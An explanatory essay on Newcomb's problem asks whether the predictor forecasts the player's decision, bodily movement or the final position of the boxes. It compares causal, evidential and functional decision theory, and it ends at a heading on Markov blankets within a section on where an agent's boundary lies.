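# What a predictor forecasts in Newcomb's problem: the agent, the body or the surroundings

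## What does Newcomb's problem leave open about the thing predicted?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps what is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a very good record forecast what the player would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The player knows these rules but not the forecast, and can no longer change what is in the boxes.

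The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Gardner devoted his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's report on readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed ways to cheat. According to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box.

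The dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about which choice is rational, and it usually skips the prior question of what exactly the predictor forecasts. The predictor might forecast the person's decision, the movements of their body, or where the boxes end up. Ordinarily, a person decides to pick up a box, their arm moves, and the box leaves the table. But a seizure could move the arm without a decision, and a gust of wind could move the box without either.

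### The case for each choice

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the lower row pays $1,000 more in either column. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. People who take one box nearly always find the million, and people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty.

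Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the option expected to cause the best results. Write M for the $1,000,000, K for the $1,000, and p for the player's probability that the million is already in the box. Nothing the player does now can influence p, so one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K, which is K more whatever p is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) expresses this idea in terms of an intervention. In a model where each variable has an equation listing its causes, one deletes the equation for the act, sets the act to a fixed value, and works out what follows. Anything not downstream of the act, such as a prediction made last week, keeps its value.

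Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the option that is the best news about the results. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, sets the two theories side by side. Both weight the value of each outcome by a probability. EDT uses the probability of each state of the world given the act, where CDT uses the unconditional probability. Let r be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for either choice. A one-boxer then expects rM and a two-boxer expects (1 − r)M + K. One-boxing is the better news when

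rM > (1 − r)M + K

2rM > M + K

r > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

So EDT favours one-boxing even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that at r = 0.9 the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Cutting the ratio of M to K from 1,000 to 10 raises the threshold only to 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal expects that many people would still take one.

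Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. It is one of the logical decision theories, and *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, covers this family. The output of the player's procedure affects both the player's act and the prediction made by Omega, the alien predictor in the entry, so a player who follows a logical decision theory wants the output to be one-boxing.

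The predictor's success rate, r, depends on what counts as a success. Suppose a predictor is right about players' decisions 99% of the time, but in 5% of games, independently of everything else, a seizure strikes after the decision and makes the player's hands do the opposite. If we score the same forecasts against what the hands did, they are right with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. Both values of r are far above 0.5005, but they differ even though the predictor and the room are the same.

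### What Nozick said the being predicts

In his 1969 essay, Nozick describes a being that can predict "your choices". In a note, he labels the options as taking only what is in the second box and taking what is in both, but he treats a correct prediction as a correct prediction of the choice. He moves between choosing and taking without comment, as anyone would when the player takes what they chose.

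Nozick's 1974 version is similar. The being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the states of human brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Some of Gardner's readers had argued that predictable decisions would not be genuine choices. Nozick found this hard to maintain, because "it appears to be the choices that are predicted". The remark supports the view that the predictor forecasts the decision, but Nozick was responding to the readers' view of free will, not distinguishing a choice from the movement that carries it out.

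Later writers have used different words for what is predicted. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the player has confidence that the predictor can forecast "your behavior", and Arbital's Omega is likewise an excellent predictor of human behaviour. In Weber State University's short statement of the rules, *Newcomb's Paradox*, the being has predicted "what you will decide". A convulsion can count as behaviour but not as a decision.

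Some of the 1974 correspondents raised the same ambiguity in a different way. One proposed to take both boxes and open only the first. Another would take only the $1,000, and a third would sell the contents of his chosen box or boxes, unseen, for $10,000. The man who never opens the opaque box has taken both boxes but claimed the contents of only one. Whether he is a two-boxer depends on whether the predictor set out to forecast which boxes he would take or which contents he would claim.

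Nozick's rule about randomising is more informative. If the being predicts that the player will consciously randomise, it leaves the opaque box empty. Nozick's examples are flipping a coin and basing the choice on whether the next object one happens to see is blue. A player who tosses a coin, as predicted, and ends up taking only the opaque box therefore gets nothing. Payment thus depends partly on how the player makes the choice, and a forecast of only how hands or boxes will move would not be enough to apply the rule. This is fairly good evidence that the being forecasts a decision. However, the rule covers only conscious randomising, not randomness that the player does not intend, such as a tremor that knocks the second box off the table.

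Neal considers the restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever a player's reasoning involves logarithms. Under Arbital's rule, Omega can also predict coin flips. Players who flip a coin are then not penalized, but the predictor must know something about coins as well as people.

Neal also gives an example in which a plan and its execution differ without any injury or weather. All players randomise. Half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart without error. If it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, its accuracy is 0.8 for what players take, although it is never wrong about what they plan. The thing predicted would change under an alternative score that Neal mentions in a footnote, which counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever the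 player's chosen probability of one-boxing is at least one half.

### What Joyce and Neal require

James M. Joyce lists five conditions that a decision must meet to count as a Newcomb problem, in his chapter of Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem*, the 2018 collection that Gallow reviews. According to Gallow, Joyce's first condition matches each possible action to a type of brain state. The player is certain that they will do the action at the later time if and only if their brain was in the matching state at the earlier time. Joyce also requires the player to believe that the prediction correlates with that earlier brain state.

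These conditions rule out part of the ambiguity. Yesterday's brain state contains no information about today's gust of wind, so a player who thought that wind might settle the outcome could not have the certainty that Joyce requires. It is less clear whether the conditions rule out a seizure, because the brain may already show the beginnings of one when the predictor examines it. A player could then be certain that someone with a brain in this condition will sweep both boxes off the table without deciding to. Joyce's condition concerns what the player will "do", and a forecast of the decision differs from a forecast of the body in whether a convulsion counts as something the player does.

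Neal objects to the brain state on other grounds. It restricts the predictor's methods for no good reason, and a brain state alone would not support highly reliable prediction anyway. Neal's own list has thirteen conditions, several of which bear on the thing predicted:

- The players are human beings, and the predictor is part of the physical world, with no power to see the future directly.
- The predictor examines the player, forecasts whether the player will take one box or two, and fills the boxes.
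- The player then has ample time to deliberate, and may drop an earlier view and reach a different one.
- After deliberating, the player takes either the opaque box or both.
- The prediction is correct with the same probability for players who take one box and for players who take two.
- Nothing the player knows should shift the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act.

In Neal's notation, the predicted event is the act of taking one or both boxes. This act comes directly after deliberation in the order of events, so the body has no chance to do something other than what the agent decided. The decision and the movement therefore agree by assumption.

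The requirement that the player's knowledge make no difference to the forecast's accuracy has a similar effect. Neal's examples of what a player may know include living in Paris and having a headache. Suppose the predictor forecasts only decisions, and the player also knows that a seizure is about to start. The forecast is then less likely to match what the player's hands take than it is for other players, so the requirement is not met. Neal's conditions would make this an invalid Newcomb problem but leave open what the predictor forecasts.

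On Neal's account, any decision that the predictor forecasts comes from deliberation that has not yet happened when the predictor makes its prediction. Neal reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn instead places the real decision before the prediction, on the ground that later thought only reveals a view the player already held. If Spohn is right, the predictor detects an existing decision and has no decision left to forecast. Neal answers that people do reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. Neal also dismisses a proposal to build a predictor on brain signals that precede awareness of a decision by 350 to 400 milliseconds, because half a second leaves the player no time to think.

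Gallow's survey of the 2018 volume suggests why the question rarely comes up. The contributors disagree even about what Newcomb's problem is, but their disputes concern the link between prediction and choice. José Luis Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different choices. Reuben Stern suggests that a player who forms an intention may be intervening, which would make the choice unpredictable. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the player should regard the choice as a cause of the earlier prediction. Each dispute is about how the player's choice relates to the prediction, and the writers can assume that everyone knows which event the choice is.

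### Two games, one undefined variable

Wolpert and Benford make the strongest charge that the problem is vague. They describe two ways of splitting up the joint probability of the player's choice and the predictor's guess. A reasoner they call Fearful assumes that the predictor controls the probability of each guess given the choice, while the player controls only how likely each choice is. If the predictor is accurate, the player should then take one box. Another reasoner, called Realist, assumes that the player can fix the probability of each choice independently of the guess, while the predictor controls only how likely each guess is. The player should then take both boxes.

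These assumptions conflict. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, greater than one half, whichever choice the player makes. Suppose also that the player sometimes takes one box and sometimes both, independently of the guess. Because the choice is independent of the guess, the predictor is equally likely to guess "both boxes" whichever choice the player makes. But given its accuracy, it must guess "both boxes" with probability α when the player takes both and 1 − α when the player takes one. So α = 1 − α, which contradicts the assumption that α is greater than one half. The same contradiction arises at any accuracy above chance, so Wolpert and Benford regard the usual emphasis on a near-perfect predictor as a distraction. They conclude that the question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game the player is in.

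Neal replies that Realist's game is not Newcomb's problem. If guesses are statistically independent of choices, the predictor has no skill, and the predictor's skill is the defining feature of the story. A two-boxer does not need that independence, because only causal influence matters in CDT, and the guess can be correlated with the choice without the choice affecting it. This convincingly answers the charge that there are two games, but it leaves open what y stands for. Fearful and Realist both use y for "the choice you actually make", and neither has to say whether that is a resolve or a movement.

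A variant described by Wolpert and Benford makes the omission easy to see. Their mathematics contains no time variable, so the "prediction" could come after the choice, and the algorithm could even observe the choice directly. A camera above the table would record which boxes left it. Film of the player's arm would show the movement, but perhaps not whether the player decided to make it.

A more formal model does not remove the difficulty by itself, because whoever builds it has to decide beforehand what the act variable records. Sjölander defines an agent as one particular setting of a model's error terms, which stand for every cause the model leaves out. In Sjölander's running example, the act is smoking, and its error term covers everything that determines whether someone smokes, apart from one genetic lesion. In a similar model of the two boxes, with their final position as the act, the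 error term would cover both a gust of wind and a change of mind, so both would belong to the agent.

### Three forecasts

Suppose, for illustration, that the player keeps whichever boxes are on the player's side of a line when a bell rings.

A forecast of the decision is a prediction of what the player's deliberation will settle on. If the player decides to take only the opaque box, a forecast of one-boxing is correct, whatever happens between the decision and the act.

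A forecast of the body predicts how the player's body will move from causes inside it, including seizures and strokes. Suppose the player decides to take only the opaque box, but a seizure sweeps both boxes over the line. If the predictor correctly forecast the body, they expected both boxes to be taken and left the opaque one empty, so the player gets $1,000. If they correctly forecast the decision, they put the million in, and the player gets $1,001,000.

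To forecast the region is to predict where the boxes end up, whatever moves them. This time the player is well, decides to one-box and pulls only the opaque box over the line, but a gust of wind then blows the transparent box over too. A predictor who correctly forecast the decision or the body's movement would have put the million in the opaque box, while one who correctly forecast the region would have left it empty.

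These forecasts differ in which event makes them true, though they can draw on the same evidence. George Fredericks, a physicist who wrote to Gardner, objected that the being could not foresee every light signal that would reach the player's eyes in time to matter. If he was right that such signals can sway a choice, forecasting the decision may require knowledge of the surroundings too.

All of this assumes one player with one decision to make. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain in some patients with severe epilepsy, and whether such a patient always reaches a single decision is disputed. If one hand pulled the opaque box over the line and pushed the transparent one away, but the other hand managed to pull the transparent one back, a predictor could still have forecast the movements of the hands and boxes, even if the patient never made a single decision.

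| What happens | Forecast of the decision | Forecast of the body | Forecast of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player resolves to one-box; a seizure sweeps both boxes over the line | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The player resolves to one-box and moves one box; wind moves the other | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| The hands of a player with a divided brain work against each other, and both boxes cross the line | In doubt: there may be no single decision | Both boxes | Both boxes |

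## What is forecast if the predictor forecasts a way of deciding?

A predictor who forecasts decisions must use something that exists before the player deliberates. It could be the player's character, the settled habits and opinions that make one choice more likely than the other. It could also be the procedure the player uses to decide, whose output the predictor might work out beforehand, much as two people can work out the same sum. Either way, a seizure or a gust of wind doesn't affect the forecast, because neither is part of how the player decides. This is the best case for reading the prediction as a forecast of the decision.

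### Reading the player's character

In an online forum discussion, one participant imagined a player called Alf, who thinks that two-boxing is right and almost always does it. Alf believes that the predictor is an excellent judge of character and will recognise him as a two-boxer, but cannot foresee rare lapses. He would therefore expect the opaque box to be empty even if he lapsed and took only that box. If he has a 1% chance of a lapse, his probabilities are as follows.

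| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Alf takes both boxes | 0 | 0.99 |
| Alf takes the opaque box | 0 | 0.01 |

Alf expects nothing given that he takes one box, and $1,000 given that he takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, even though the predictor is right in 99% of his games. The threshold of 0.5005, above which EDT favours one-boxing, is calculated for forecasts that are equally accurate for either choice, whereas Alf's forecast is always right when he takes both boxes and always wrong when he takes one. Neal notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi read the requirement of a highly accurate predictor as a claim about overall accuracy, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal requires the same accuracy for each choice, and by that condition Alf is not facing a Newcomb problem.

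Beth, by contrast, habitually takes one box. If she thinks the predictor will have filled the opaque box even if she takes both boxes this time, she too should take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But if she accepts this argument, she has reason to doubt that she ever had a one-boxer's character, and so to doubt that the million is there. CDT and EDT also both imply that someone who expects to meet such a predictor does best to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines them.

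The advice to Alf changes if the predictor can foresee his lapses. If the forecast is right 90% of the time for each choice, EDT favours one-boxing, as in the standard problem. Alf's inventor doubted that a predictor would bother with such forecasts, because always predicting that Alf will two-box is wrong in only 1% of his games, while the more elaborate forecast is wrong in 10%. Likewise, a forecaster in a desert does better to announce "no rain" every day than to use a model that is wrong one day in ten. Another participant replied that rare events can still be predictable. A fire alarm is nearly always silent, but anyone who understands alarms expects it to sound if there is a fire.

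It takes very little foresight to change EDT's answer. Let q be the probability that the million is in the box given that Alf takes one box, and s the probability that it is there given that he takes both. EDT favours one-boxing when

qM > sM + K

q − s > K/M = 0.001.

If the predictor never mistakes an ordinary game for a lapse, s is zero, and foreseeing slightly more than one lapse in a thousand is enough. A predictor who foresaw two lapses in a thousand would be wrong in 0.998% of Alf's games, slightly less often than one who always called him a two-boxer. The comparison with the desert therefore works only against a predictor who raises many false alarms.

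Whether anyone could foresee a lapse depends on when its causes arise. A thorough enough examination could reveal causes already in Alf's brain, but not a few stray neurons that fire afterwards and tip the choice the other way.

Alf's reasoning also depends on his knowing what kind of player he is. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that the contestant knows how philosophy students choose, so she could tell that the box was empty before she chose. In Neal's altered version, the contestant has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has not heard her fellow students' opinions. If she thinks of herself as a typical student, her own choice is evidence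 of how such students choose, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted.

Suppose half of all players are one-boxers by character and half are two-boxers, everyone acts in character 99% of the time, and nobody knows their own character. The predictor reads character perfectly. A player who takes one box can then expect $990,000, and a player who takes both can expect $11,000. Because players don't know their own character, EDT favours one-boxing, even though the predictor is no better at foreseeing lapses than the one Alf imagined.

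A player's character is evidence about his decision but is distinct from it. If Alf changes his mind for once and decides to take one box, a predictor who tried to forecast his decision was wrong, but one who tried only to say what kind of player he is made no mistake.

### A choice already under way

A player's character and decision would be less distinct if Spohn were right that the real decision comes before the prediction. Spohn admits, in a passage that Viger and colleagues quote, that being decided all along without ever having thought about the matter "sounds strange", and he calls this the only weak part of his account. Viger and colleagues suggest that he treat a decision as a process instead of a momentary event. The process has begun by the time of Cassandra's interview and ends when the player takes one box or two.

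The argument starts from the idea that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices mostly fit together over time. Someone's political opinions, for example, are a good guide to which new laws they will support. The player's state of mind at the interview likewise shapes both Cassandra's impression of the player and the player's eventual choice. Because that state of mind is a common cause of the prediction and the act, the two are not independent, and the player should take one box.

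Viger and colleagues compare this to a golf swing. Golf teachers stress the follow-through, although it cannot affect the ball, which has already left the club. But a golfer who plans to stop short will swing differently before the club reaches the ball. Likewise, a player who will end up taking both boxes shows signs of it at the interview.

The comparison also helps clarify what Cassandra predicts. Suppose a wasp stings a golfer just after a clean strike and she drops the club. The ball still flies well, because its flight depended on the swing she was making and not on whether she finished it. A seizure that interrupts the player after the interview would similarly leave intact the process on which Cassandra based her prediction. Viger and colleagues discuss another interruption, in which the contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed plays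 instead. They agree that the friend should take both boxes. Cassandra's forecast was about the contestant, and it does not become a forecast about the friend when the friend plays. To predict where the boxes would end up, a predictor would have needed to foresee the illness and the replacement.

Neal makes the same reply to Viger and colleagues as to Spohn, that people can reconsider. The reply is stronger against Spohn, because Viger and colleagues already expect players to change their minds, perhaps several times, and hold that even a last-minute change is preceded by signs. In their example, Cassandra foresees that a player will convince herself that she will take one box, infer that she must have convinced Cassandra too, and then reach for both.

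But an event can be predictable before it has begun. Suppose a player reads an unfamiliar argument after the interview and finds it persuasive. Cassandra may have known beforehand that such an argument would persuade the player, but the player had not yet started, in any ordinary sense, to be persuaded. Viger and colleagues nearly concede this when discussing predictions made in the remote past. They maintain that the predictor would still be following a causal chain that ends in the choice, but accept that only the last small part of it would consist of the player's own thoughts. The earlier parts may be good evidence for a forecast, but they are not a decision in progress.

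Alf's lapses are also a difficulty for Viger and colleagues' argument. They hold that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last instant would be acting against her own psychological history, and therefore irrationally. That may be true, but people sometimes act irrationally, and Cassandra's errors may occur mostly in those cases.

### Working out the output of a procedure

A predictor can also forecast the decision by working out what the player's reasoning will conclude. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) represents the decision-maker as a computational process, and FDT develops the same idea. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares the player and the predictor's model of the player to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are adding 6,288 and 1,048 and one displays 7,336, the other almost certainly does too. Neither display causes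 the other, but they agree because both calculators are working out the same sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two things "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. The function's output fixes what each of them does, as the answer to the sum fixes both displays. Not every match is of this kind. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would do nothing to the other. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a player who follows FDT reasons as follows:

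1. My way of deciding is a function, which takes my beliefs and goals and returns an act.
2. The predictor has a model of that function, whether in mind, on paper or in a computer simulation.
3. If the function returns one-boxing, I take one box and the predictor has very likely forecast one-boxing. I can expect $990,000.
4. If it returns two-boxing, I take both boxes and the predictor has very likely forecast two-boxing. I can expect $11,000.
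5. One-boxing is better, so the function returns one-boxing.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the same structure in terms of descent. The player's act now and Omega's act in the past both descend from one computation, so the player recalculates both when supposing a different output. CDT also has the player suppose a change and trace what follows, but Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two theories by what they change. CDT intervenes on a physical fact about how the player's body behaves, while FDT intervenes on a logical fact about how the player's decision function behaves. This distinction between the body and the decision is as clear as any in the literature on Newcomb's problem, although they draw it to say what the player should reason about, not to define what the predictor forecasts.

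A predictor of this kind forecasts the output of a player's procedure, so two players who reason in quite different ways receive the same forecast if they reach the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards players who predictably one-box, regardless of how or why they do so. They imagine a different predictor that rewards players for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else. Players who followed that rule would prosper, but nobody would conclude that the rule was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would also consider it unfair to scan a player's brain and punish the player for following CDT.

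FDT's argument for one-boxing therefore requires a forecast that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but the cancer does not depend on anyone's reasoning about whether to smoke, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. Cassandra's question about philosophy students may be more like the lesion than the calculator. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT fails to one-box in most instances of Newcomb's problem. Predictors who rely on such correlations seem to be the obvious examples. A defender of FDT could answer that philosophy students two-box because of how they reason, so Cassandra's statistics reflect many runs of a similar procedure. The defender would then have to say how similar the procedures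 must be.

### When the calculator breaks

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for malfunctions, such as a cosmic ray that strikes a calculator's circuits and changes the number on its display. One calculator is therefore a very good but imperfect guide to another. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a similar example, in which two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086. We would treat all three displays as evidence about a single ideal result and attribute the different one to a small random factor in the transistors. In a diagram of what depends on what, the ideal result is above the displays, so a fault in one calculator changes its own display but not the ideal result.

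If the player's act is like a display, a convulsion changes which boxes the player takes without changing the output of the player's procedure, so a predictor who forecast the output has made no mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this possibility out of their formal model of Newcomb's problem. In that model, setting the output to one-boxing makes it certain that the player takes one box and 99% likely that the million is there, so all the error is the predictor's. Their verbal version is more careful, since in it the player's body "almost surely takes one box".

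Suppose we add the missing error, so that the player's hands do the opposite of what the procedure returns in 5% of games, and the predictor is always right about whatever they forecast. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Output of the player's procedure | Predictor forecasts the output | Predictor forecasts the body |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| Two-boxing | $950 | $50,950 |

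One-boxing is the better output in both columns, so FDT recommends it in either game. This recommendation therefore doesn't help us decide which event the predictor forecasts, even though that makes a difference of about $50,000 to the player.

FDT and EDT can also disagree when an agent might malfunction. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a very small chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. For an agent who almost always takes $1, taking $100 is evidence that a ray struck her, so EDT favours taking $1. CDT and FDT both favour taking $100, because neither treats the choice as evidence about the ray.

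Alf is in a similar position if his lapses are malfunctions. EDT favours two-boxing because one-boxing would suggest an unforeseen lapse. Under FDT, Alf should ask what the predictor would have forecast if his reasoning had led to one-boxing. If the predictor judges character by following how Alf reasons, the forecast would have been different and the million would probably be in the box. FDT therefore favours one-boxing even though the predictor cannot foresee his lapses.

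### The whole person and the smaller procedure

Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the smaller decision procedure inside that person. A predictor may have no idea what someone would draw on a whiteboard but still be able to tell whether they would one-box. The drawing might depend on the person's memories, recent thoughts and the feeling of the wind on their face. The choice between the boxes may depend on little more than a comparison of payoffs, which many other people would make in the same way. Soares therefore concludes that the procedure controls the earlier prediction and he, as a whole person, does not, because the predictor reasoned about the procedure.

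If this is right, a forecast of the decision can be a forecast about a small part of the player, though how small depends on the player. Soares accepts that when someone is still torn between decision theories, their choice depends on much more of them, including quirks of personality and whatever arguments they have just heard. For such a player, there is little difference between the procedure and the person. This is probably true of most human players in Neal's version of the problem, who have ample time to think and may change their minds.

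Even a simple procedure needs inputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, describes an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm combined with credences (how strongly the agent believes various things) and utilities (how much it values various outcomes). Two players could run the same algorithm and still choose differently if only one of them believed the predictor's record. So the predictor would have to know what the player believes and wants as well as how the player reasons.

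### Supposing a different output

FDT requires players to suppose that their procedure returns something it does not return. If a procedure returns one-boxing on certain inputs, it does so of logical necessity, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They avoid it in their equations by assuming a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output. They do not know how to derive such a diagram from observation and experiment, and describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

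The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares leave the impossible supposition unexplained, and asks why a player should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This supposition is not contradictory, since a player can easily imagine having been a different kind of person.

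Yudkowsky and Soares consider a closely related proposal, in which players ask what would happen if they used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor forecasts the output of the function the player actually uses, so the player would still have to imagine the predictor making a different forecast about that function, which brings back the original difficulty.

How good this reply is depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor examined this player, a different kind of player would have produced different results, which would have caused a different forecast. The player then needs only Schwarz's supposition. But if the predictor worked out the procedure's output without meeting the player, as two separate calculators arrive at the same sum, the forecast would have been the same even if the player had been a different kind of person. In that case, only a supposition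 about the procedure itself changes both the act and the forecast. Schwarz's proposal thus fits a predictor who forecasts what this person is disposed to do, and FDT's fits one who forecasts the output of a procedure that anyone might run.

### Is there a fact about which procedure a player runs?

MacAskill's more basic objection is that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process is running, which would make FDT's recommendations indeterminate. A device with two switches and a lamp shows why someone might think this. The lamp lights only when both switches are on. If "on" means yes, the device computes "and", because the answer is yes only when both inputs are yes. If "on" means no, the same device computes "or", because the answer is no only when both inputs are no.

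One reply is that players don't need such a fact, only a model of what depends on what. Two reasonable people may build different models, just as they may start from different probabilities. The drawback is that people then have one more thing to disagree about and no way to settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are, and say they speak of a shared function only to simplify the explanation.

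That may be good enough for a player who has to choose. It is less helpful for judging whether the forecast was correct, because we have to know what was forecast. We can check the forecast against the boxes the player takes when everything works as it should, but otherwise we need to know what the procedure returned, and it may be unclear which procedure it was. The calculator that shows 56,086 might be a faulty multiplier, or it might be correctly computing a function that matches multiplication on every other input. We call it faulty because we know what its makers built it to do.

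Nobody built Alf to a specification, so his rare one-boxing could be either a slip in a procedure that returns two-boxing or the proper output of a procedure that returns one-boxing in one game out of a hundred. Alf's conviction that two-boxing is right is some reason to call it a slip, but a player who is still wavering has no such conviction, and a player with brain damage may be unsure whether their old procedure is still running. The predictor who forecast two-boxing was right about Alf's decision if his one-boxing was a slip, and wrong if it was the proper output of his procedure.

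## Where could a boundary around the agent be drawn?

A predictor who forecasts what an agent will do needs a rule for what belongs to the agent. Suppose a player, Nora, distrusts her judgement under pressure. A month before the game, she writes in a notebook, "Take only the opaque box." The predictor makes the forecast a week before the game. On the day, Nora reads the note and follows it. If a prankster had changed it to "Take both" the night before, she would have taken both.

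If the notebook is part of the agent, the prankster changed the agent, and otherwise the prankster changed only what the agent read. Forecasting an abstract procedure doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to say whether Nora runs the procedure alone or with her notebook.

### Why a physical agent has no boundary given in advance

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can only see through a screen and affect through a controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kinds of parts as her surroundings and is smaller than they are. She can reason about and alter herself, and she has no well-defined input or output channels. The action she takes is just another fact about her world.

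Our best theories of rational choice mostly describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong for Emmy with a simple choice between $5 and $10. An agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each option, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Given enough time, it will prove "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," and so it takes the $5. The second half of that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.

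The mistake is easy to see from outside, because we can imagine putting a different agent into the same problem. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who imagines this has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and making that division is most of the task. In Newcomb's problem, several pieces may roughly fit the hole, since a good predictor may contain a model of the player. Players may think they control what an exact copy does or only what they do themselves, depending on where they draw the boundary around themselves.

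### The skin

The most familiar proposal is that the agent is whatever lies inside the player's skin. A pacemaker is then part of the agent, but a wristwatch and Nora's notebook are not. A seizure starts inside the agent. A forecast of the body uses this boundary, which is easy to check.

The main objection to drawing the boundary at the skin is that the skin has little to do with how people reach their choices. If Nora had memorised her instruction instead of writing it down, it would have been inside her skin and done the same job. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) raises a similar question about where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman uses specialised tools. A defender of the skin could reply that location matters in practice, because a prankster can rewrite a notebook much more easily than a memory. That is true, but it makes the skin only a rough guide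 to what is hard to tamper with, and a locked notebook would be nearly as safe as a memory.

A boundary at the skin may also include too much. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides the player into an epistemic system, which works out what the world is like, and a decision system, which computes the choice. The epistemic system may know exactly what the decision system was like a few seconds ago and still be unsure what it will do next. If the predictor forecasts only the decision system's output, much of what is inside Nora's skin is irrelevant, while the notebook performs much of that system's function.

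### The intentional stance

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an agent is whatever we can best predict by assigning it beliefs and goals. This definition doesn't refer to location. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, we expect her to speed up when the bus comes into view. We don't need to know anything about her muscles, only that she wants to catch the bus and believes she might miss it.

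We can predict that Nora will one-box by supposing that she wants money and trusts the predictor's record. If she would do the same without the notebook, we don't need to include the notebook in the agent. But if she would panic without it and take both boxes, supposing a wish for money predicts the behaviour of Nora and the notebook together better than that of Nora alone. Under the stance, that is a reason to treat the two as one agent.

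One objection is that accidents can look like the pursuit of a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so behaves just as it would if it wanted to reduce the flow of water. The paper uses the example against a formal version of the stance, on which a system is an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. It adds that this version fails when there are very few possible behaviours, because the description is already as short as it can be. A single choice between one box and two allows only two behaviours, so it could not show whether the agent was Nora alone or Nora with her notebook.

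A defender of the stance could look at a longer record of Nora's choices, or ask what she would have done if the payoffs had been different. The rock would have blocked the pipe whatever anyone wanted. This is a good reply, but it makes the stance more like the causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose as an alternative.

Another difficulty is that an interpretation can fit a system without describing anything it does. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats a system as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as the beliefs of a decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. Even a machine with no outputs can meet this condition, although its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation. A paralysed player who resolves to one-box could therefore count as an agent, which is suitable if the predictor forecasts the player's decision but not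 if it forecasts what the player's body does.

### Markov blankets

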